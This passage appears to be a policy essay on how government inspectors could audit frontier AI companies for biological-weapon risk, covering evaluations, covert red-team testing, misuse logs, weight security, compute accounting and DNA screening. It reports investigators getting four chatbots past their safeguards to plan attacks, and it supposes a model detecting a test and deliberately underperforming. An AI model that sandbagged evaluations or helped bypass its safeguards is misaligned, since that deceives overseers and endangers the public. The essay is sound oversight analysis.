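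Fear can also keep staff silent. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed because of their contact with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. Interviewing only one engineer exposes that person, but if inspectors interview 30 people for the same length of time, managers cannot easily tell who raised a problem.

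Employees may speak more candidly if an interview is not recorded, although a recording is better evidence. Inspectors could begin without one and ask for a signed statement only if they need to rely on an answer. They should then look for a document that supports the answer. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. It is sensible to corroborate what employees say, but a government inspector should not need the company to confirm it.

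If several interviewees use the same unusual phrase, a lawyer has probably prepared them. Inspectors can ask each one to describe an ordinary working day, which is harder to rehearse.

### 5. Repeat biological tests with safeguards on and off

Inspectors first check that the model's fingerprint matches the declaration. They then repeat a sample of the company's own biology tests with the safeguards off to see whether they get the published results, which can expose cherry-picking. Next they run private tests the company has never seen, which can expose a model that has learned the familiar questions. Because the private results have no earlier scores to compare with, inspectors should give the same questions to an older model too.

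Running the same questions with the safeguards on shows how much protection they add in the version customers use. A few hundred attempts can easily miss rare failures. If a filter lets through one dangerous request in 1,000, inspectors who make 300 attempts have only a 26% chance of seeing it fail, and they need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance. Experts who look for weak points will find some failures faster, so the agency should use both methods.

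Inspectors also have to choose which versions of a model to test. Testing only the finished version is cheaper, but Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the worst risks can arise during internal use, long before release. For biology, the agency should at least test the strongest version that employees can use.

If the supposedly unprotected model still refuses questions, the company has supplied the wrong version or left some of its safety training in place. A score well below the company's own is also suspicious, because the inspectors may have used the model badly, or the model may have detected the test and deliberately underperformed. Specialists should therefore examine the model's inner workings before anyone reports the score as reassuring.

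Measuring uplift would take a separate trial like Hong's.

### Testing without the company's knowledge

During an announced test, the company can watch the inspectors' accounts more closely than it watches others. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) avoided this problem in spring 2026 by having its investigators pose as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO chose the four from survey and web-traffic data, then randomly assigned two to a mass-casualty bombing scenario and two to an electrical grid attack scenario, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. GAO published the findings on 18 November but withheld the prompts, the methods and which chatbot produced each plan.

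All four chatbots refused some requests, but each gave the investigators usable information in less than 12 hours. The investigators assembled the plans from the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience. They consulted experts, including a bomb squad commander who confirmed that a device would detonate, according to Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*. Visits to the proposed sites exposed errors, such as misplaced roads on a map. GAO judged the plans largely viable. It acknowledged that many of the details were already online but said AI had cut weeks or months of planning to hours, CBS News reported.

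The plans involved explosives, drones and firearms. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* describes both grid attacks as drone attacks, but CBS News and Cybernews report that one used firearms. GAO did not report a biological scenario, and companies often have stricter filters for biology, so the results do not show how a chatbot would respond to someone who wanted a pathogen.

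Anthropic objected that GAO had no comparison group without AI and so could not measure uplift. GAO agreed that such a comparison would be useful but said it was outside the investigation's scope. It also acknowledged running too few trials to rank the platforms. OpenAI complained that GAO had not clearly separated ChatGPT's contributions from those of the investigators. OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 responses, this time using GPT-6 Astra, and reported more refusals, but no independent party has checked this, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*. Google said GAO had tested earlier models. SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, said it treats paid American accounts, which GAO used, as lower risk.

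Anthropic is right about uplift, but the test showed that a determined customer could get past the safeguards of all four products. It also gave some evidence about monitoring. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO could not tell whether this was a safety measure or an error, so covert testers should save their own copy of every exchange.

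In a biological version, investigators should not copy GAO's method completely, because assembling a viable plan would create the document they want to keep from others. They could instead use questions that experts have graded by risk, and stop once the model answers one it should refuse. They should also tell one senior FBI official beforehand, in case the company reports their accounts.

### 6. Examine misuse logs and access to the weights

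Inspectors can search customers' conversations themselves or ask the company to search while they watch. Their own search is more independent, but it exposes many innocent people's questions to the government. A supervised search is the better starting point if inspectors choose the search terms and test how well the search works.

Inspectors can estimate how often a company's monitoring misses misuse by planting harmless conversations that it ought to flag. If it misses five out of 50, the true miss rate could be from about 3% to 22%, so inspectors need to plant a few hundred to get a useful figure. They should also trace some real cases from the first alert to the final decision, and compare the dates with that of any report to the authorities.

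Inspectors check who may use a model with fewer safeguards by comparing the approval files they sampled with the accounts that actually have this access. An account without a file is a more serious finding than a file with a missing signature. The agency can also apply for access in the name of a fake research institute, as GAO did with licences for radioactive material.

Inspectors check the weights by comparing the declared copies with those on the company's storage systems, and the list of authorised people with the logs of who opened or moved the files. They can review the company's existing security tests, which is quick and safe, or hire specialists to attempt a realistic theft, which may reveal a route that nobody had considered. The specialists should try to move a harmless file of similar size, so that a successful test does not put the real weights at risk.

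Shared passwords and logs that administrators can edit are bad signs even if nothing is missing, because nobody could prove who had copied a file.

### 7. Report, set deadlines and return

The company should see a draft of the inspection report and have a few days to correct factual errors, but it should not edit the conclusions. The agency then needs to write a full report for the company and cleared officials, and a public summary that gives the scope, the main findings and what inspectors could not check.

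Anthropic's recent dealings with METR show why the agency should control the redactions. In a study separate from the embedded programme, METR examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It had the right to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others to go faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. His concern is reasonable, and would be more so for biology, but the company under examination should not decide what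 the public may read.

Deadlines for fixing a problem should depend on how dangerous it is. The Federal Select Agent Program's ten working days for an urgent warning would be far too slow for a filter that the company could fix in an afternoon. Inspectors who find a way to get high-risk biological answers from a model should tell the company that day and expect a repair or a restriction within two or three days. The company might get a month to fix missing logs, and longer to change how its leaders approve a release.

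Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes its models and filters. Inspectors should therefore state which versions each finding covers, and the finding should expire when the company changes those versions significantly. Inspectors should return after a new leading model or a serious incident, and occasionally without notice. They should bring new test questions each time, because a company can teach a model to refuse the old ones without fixing the weakness they exposed.

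## What an inspection cannot establish

A company may have lost a copy of a model's weights, trained an undeclared second model or missed a dangerous customer even if inspectors find every declared copy in the right place, reproduce the company's test scores and see nothing alarming in the logs. Better methods can narrow some of these gaps, but some of those methods are not ready.

### Copies and undeclared models

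Copying a model's weights leaves the original file unchanged, so inspectors who count the declared copies cannot rule out another one on a drive in somebody's house. Transfer logs help, but they miss any transfer the system did not record. A company can also limit how fast data leaves the computers that store the weights. Because the files are so large, a thief might then need days or weeks to send out a copy, which gives security staff time to notice. Neither measure helps with a copy taken before the measure was in place.

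Undeclared models are easier to find, because training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Inspectors can keep accounts for computing much as the IAEA does for plutonium:

unexplained chip-hours = chips × hours − chip-hours of declared work

Suppose a company runs 100,000 chips for 90 days, which is 216 million chip-hours, and its declared work explains 95% of them. If each chip performs about 400 trillion useful operations a second, the other 5% comes to about 1.6 × 10^25 operations. That exceeds the 10^25 training operations above which the EU's AI Act applies its strictest duties to a model. The unexplained hours may just be idle or broken chips, but inspectors would need records accurate to within a few per cent to rule out a large hidden model.

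Small projects could go undetected even with good computing records. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check whether anyone is breaking a ban on AI research. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the most advanced AI, and wrote the paper with that halt in mind, but many of the methods would also suit a biological inspection. The paper cites an analysis of two leading models, which found that about half of the technical advances behind them had needed the equivalent of fewer than eight high-end chips. No known method could reliably find every group of chips that small. Extra training to make an existing model better at biology can also be a small project, so computing records are unlikely to reveal it.

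Ansari rates 20 hardware methods by how close they are to use. The five below would help most with computing accounts.

| Method | What it could show | Main weakness | Ready? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' billing records | Who used which chips, and for how long | They omit a company's own data centres | Now |
| Software that recognises AI training | Whether a group of chips is training a model; 95% accurate in one set of trials | Nobody has systematically tested it against people who disguise their work | Now, if the cloud provider cooperates |
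| Electricity meters and infrared images | Whether a large data centre is running, even an undeclared one | They cannot distinguish AI training from, say, climate simulation | Now, for rough estimates |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Who is renting the chips | Providers do not pool their information | Soon |
| Tamper-resistant meters inside chips | How many operations each chip has performed | No working prototype | After 18 months to four years of development, and about four more years to spread |

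Some Nvidia chips already count their own operations. Ansari considers these counters weak evidence because engineers designed them to find faults and the chip's control software can access them. Even a perfect counter would measure only the amount of computing. It couldn't show what a model was learning, because a chip does the same kind of arithmetic for virology as for French.

### What a test leaves open

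A test shows what the testers managed to get out of a model in the time they had. An attacker may have more time, other skills or better equipment.

The equipment connected to a model can greatly affect what it can do. In 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported connecting GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, which people still had to keep running. Over six rounds they tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of making a standard protein from $698 to $422 a gram, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. Inspectors who had only asked GPT-5 written questions would have learned little about how well it could improve an experiment by trial and error.

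Scores also vary widely between tasks that sound alike. Jassi Pannu, a doctor at Johns Hopkins University, told a House subcommittee in *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology* (2025) that the best models beat most human experts on one set of tests, at jobs such as managing robotic laboratory equipment, but on another were still far from completing a computational biology project alone. An agency that had chosen only one of these tests would have overestimated or underestimated what the models could do.

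The most demanding remedy is to train a copy of the model further on biology before testing it, since a thief with the weights could do the same. This creates a more dangerous model than the one the company built, so inspectors should do it only on isolated computers and delete the copy afterwards. The result would still be a lower bound on what the model can do, though a more informative one. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

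No inspector should certify that a model cannot help someone make a biological weapon. An inspector can certify, for example, that four virologists spent 200 hours with a version of the model without safeguards, and that it crossed the danger threshold on two of five tasks. A reader can then judge whether 200 hours was enough.

### The day after the visit

A company can retrain a model, loosen a filter or approve a new customer the day after inspectors leave. The law could require it to report such changes, with a new fingerprint for each new version of the weights. For public products, the agency could check for changes by running the same harmless test questions every day from ordinary accounts. It cannot test internal models this way, so it has to rely on resident inspectors or on records that the company cannot secretly alter.

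Tamper-evident records can meet part of that need. Each entry in such a log includes a fingerprint calculated from the entry before it, and every evening the company sends the latest fingerprint to the agency. If someone edits a March entry in June, that entry's fingerprint changes, and so does every later one. The log then no longer matches the fingerprints the agency holds. Ansari argues that this is the right standard for chips as well. Designers would aim to make tampering visible, as the IAEA does with its seals, rather than impossible.

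Software for linking log entries in this way already exists, and a company could use it now for access to weights, changes to filters and approvals of customers. Doing the same for everything that runs on every chip is much harder, and Brundage and colleagues thought it might be possible by late 2027 at the earliest. Neither version can establish whether an entry is true or whether one is missing. If an employee copies a file in a way that the system does not log, the record will omit the copy, but the chain of fingerprints will still be intact.

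### Ten conversations in ten million

Suppose a company has records of 10 million conversations, and in 10 of them someone got help with a biological weapon. By the IAEA's sampling formula, inspectors who want a 90% chance of finding at least one must read this many at random:

10,000,000 × (1 − 0.1^(1/10)) ≈ 2.1 million

At a minute each, reviewing the conversations would take one person about 20 years of full-time work. The inspectors would also read what people had asked in about two million innocent conversations.

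Inspectors need a targeted search, and the easiest place to start is the conversations flagged by the company's own filter. If the filter has flagged 10,000 conversations, including eight of the 10 harmful ones, inspectors can read about 2,500 of those and have a 90% chance of finding at least one harmful conversation. But they will not find the two that the filter missed, and they would have to read 6.8 million of the remaining conversations at random to have a 90% chance of finding one of them. Inspectors who rely on the company's filter will therefore mostly find misuse that the company could already have found.

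Inspectors can depend less on the company by running their own search software on its computers. If the software searched 10 million harmless conversations and wrongly flagged one in 1,000, it would produce about 10,000 false alarms, which one person could read in roughly a month. Searching on this scale is realistic, since Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts. The inspectors' software will also miss some harmful conversations, but they may not be the same ones the company's software misses. Planted test conversations can show how much each program misses.

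Inspectors can only examine conversations that still exist. Companies delete many of them after a set period, and some business customers have contracts under which the company keeps none. A privacy rule that shortens this period also leaves inspectors less time to examine them. Keeping flagged biology conversations longer than the rest would be a reasonable compromise, though the company's filter would still decide which ones are flagged.

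### Employees who come forward

When a test result is buried or a log is missing, at least one employee usually knows. Scher ranks whistleblowers first among the ways to discover secret AI projects, and proposes copying the reward scheme of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. The SEC gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010.

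A scheme that pays whistleblowers a share of fines needs large fines. California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation, so a reward at the SEC's rates would be at most $100,000 to $300,000 per violation. An employee with shares worth millions could lose money by coming forward. The FRONTIER Act's daily fines could pay for much larger rewards.

Legal protection for whistleblowers also has gaps. SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks, but only if their job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. A software engineer who noticed a strange file transfer might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of lawbreaking, but much of what inspectors would want to hear about is legal. For example, no federal law stops a company from releasing a model after a worrying biology test.

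Confidentiality agreements also discourage employees from disclosing information, especially since OpenAI dismissed three employees in October. A statute should say that no contract can stop an employee from giving information to the inspectorate. It should also set up a secure channel for biological test results, because an employee who sent them to a journalist could spread the dangerous ideas the tests were meant to find.

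Inspectors can ask employees for signed statements rather than wait for someone to come forward. Scher suggests that five or more employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that no forbidden work is under way. For biology, they could sign that the company's list of models and tests is complete. A manager trying to hide a model would then have to deceive or recruit all of them, although each can vouch only for what they have seen. Scher also lists polygraphs but acknowledges that scientists have not shown them to be reliable for screening staff, so inspectors would do better to spend the time on documents.

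### Is the laboratory the wrong place to look?

A sceptic could accept every remedy so far and still object that inspecting laboratories would miss misuse that happens elsewhere. Part of this objection concerns open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. People can run these models on their own computers, where the developer cannot monitor their use, and can modify them so that they no longer refuse harmful requests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months.

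On that estimate, an ability that inspectors find in a closed model in January could appear in a downloadable model in May. A thorough inspection takes months, so the final report might come out about when that model does. Four months is a rough guide to the gap in general ability, and the gap in biology could be longer or shorter. It would be longer if developers left the most dangerous material out of the training data.

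This is a strong argument against relying on inspection of closed models to keep an ability out of circulation, but a weaker one against inspecting them at all, because the result would give governments early warning. Four months is too short to pass most laws but long enough to update a screening list or brief hospitals.

Officials can test an open-weight model without anyone's permission, but only after its release, when nobody can recall it. An inspection is most useful just before the developer publishes the weights. American inspectors could require this only of companies in the United States, and many of the strongest open-weight models come from China.

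Specialised biology models are another gap. Developers train them on DNA sequences, protein structures and similar data instead of ordinary text. In August 2026 *Science* published a study in which researchers from Stanford and the Arc Institute, a non-profit research centre, used AI to design the genomes of 16 working viruses. The viruses infect bacteria and could lead to new treatments, according to Hindustan Times. Many practical steps separate such a design from anything dangerous.

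Pannu told the subcommittee that chatbots could enable more people to carry out an attack, while specialised biology models could make the worst possible attack worse. Developers often released the specialised models without basic safety checks. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was testing chatbots for biological risk but had not given the specialised models the same attention. Pannu asked Congress to let the centre define the narrow group of biology models that need oversight and to require it to revise the definition at least every six months.

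An inspectorate designed for frontier AI laboratories would miss most work on biology models. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers, for example, would inspect only the largest developers, not universities. Stationing inspectors in every university department that trains a biology model would be impractical, but a safety check before release, required as a condition of research funding, would cover many of the same people at much lower cost.

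The sceptics' best argument is that a model's advice is not enough to make a weapon without materials, equipment and skill. Hong's trial showed how often novices fail even when they have the materials and equipment. A government with limited money might therefore do more good by monitoring the materials.

### Screening DNA orders

Many laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order. Suppliers that screen their orders compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins, and check that the customer is legitimate. Several suppliers formed a consortium in 2009 to do this voluntarily.

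On 4 June 2026 Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, joined scientists, security experts and DNA manufacturers in asking Congress to make screening of DNA orders compulsory. *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (FAI, 2026) contains the letter, which the Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative-leaning think tank, helped to organise. The signatories also wanted suppliers to keep records of every order, so that investigators could trace a threat that got through, and wanted the same checks for machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. NSCEB (2026), the national commission on biotechnology and security, counted 69 signatories that week, and more signed later.

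The letter's signatories called the evidence about current threats "genuinely mixed" and wrote that the case for screening did not depend on any particular view of AI. They included Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*. Semafor described the letter less carefully, as a call for laws to prevent people from using AI to create biological weapons.

The AI executives who signed the letter were asking for rules on another industry, and it contains no new duty for AI developers. That suited them, but it does not make the proposal wrong. The DNA manufacturers who would bear much of the cost also signed. The chief executive of one manufacturer argued in The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that a rule without audits or consequences amounts to a voluntary guideline. That argument could also apply to the AI companies' safety commitments.

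On 29 January Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced S. 3741, which Amy Klobuchar co-sponsors. It would direct the Commerce Department to make suppliers screen orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). It would also create a place for testing biosecurity tools at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). One of the letter's organisers called the idea "bipartisan, concrete, achievable, and noncontroversial", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (2026). A House bill followed on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Neither bill had become law by mid-November, and both will expire on 3 January unless Congress acts first.

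The White House moved sooner, issuing a policy on 5 November for people and organisations that receive federal life-science funding, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit. Funding recipients will have to buy synthetic DNA only from approved suppliers. Those suppliers must use software that NIST has checked to screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA. They must also verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New DNA-making machines must not run any job that the approved software has not authorised. A researcher who breaks the rules could lose funding at once and be ineligible for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

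Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from any supplier, which is a serious gap in a policy meant to stop terrorists. The Institute for Progress, the letter's other organiser, reports in *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* that past tests have shown a determined buyer could get hazardous sequences because some suppliers screened badly or not at all. NIST also has a great deal to do in a short time without guaranteed funding.

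Biosecurity experts were fairly positive about the new US rules on synthetic DNA. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, 王 (2026) quotes Drew Endy of Stanford, who called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought the policy would make misuse harder but found some of its key wording vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that it applies only in the United States and does not cover machines already in use. She called screening one tool among many and wanted more spending on vaccines and hospitals. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to meet American rules, so the gap in coverage abroad may shrink.

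Congress does not have to choose between compulsory screening of every buyer's DNA orders and inspection of AI laboratories, because the two measures deal with different failures. A DNA supplier cannot find out that an AI company has left its weights unprotected or ignored a bad test result, and screening does not stop someone from obtaining a dangerous organism or toxin without ordering DNA. If Congress did have to choose, screening should probably come first, because it is cheaper, the industry wants it, and it works the same way whether the buyer used a closed model, an open-weight model, stolen weights or a textbook.

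Two imperfect barriers can stop many more people than one. If model safeguards stopped 60% of attempts and screening stopped 70%, only 12% would get past both, provided the two failed independently. Their failures might not be independent. In October 2025 researchers showed in computer tests that some protein sequences redesigned by AI could evade the screening software. They did not show that the designs would be dangerous, and the software companies issued fixes before the study appeared. An inspection could check whether a new model makes this problem worse, so that screeners could prepare before its release.

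A trusted insider like Bruce Ivins, with a real laboratory and a clean record, would probably pass both the customer check at a DNA supplier and the access check at an AI company. Each company might have one odd request on file and think little of it. An agency that received suspicious-order reports from the supplier and misuse reports from the AI company could notice that they concerned the same person.
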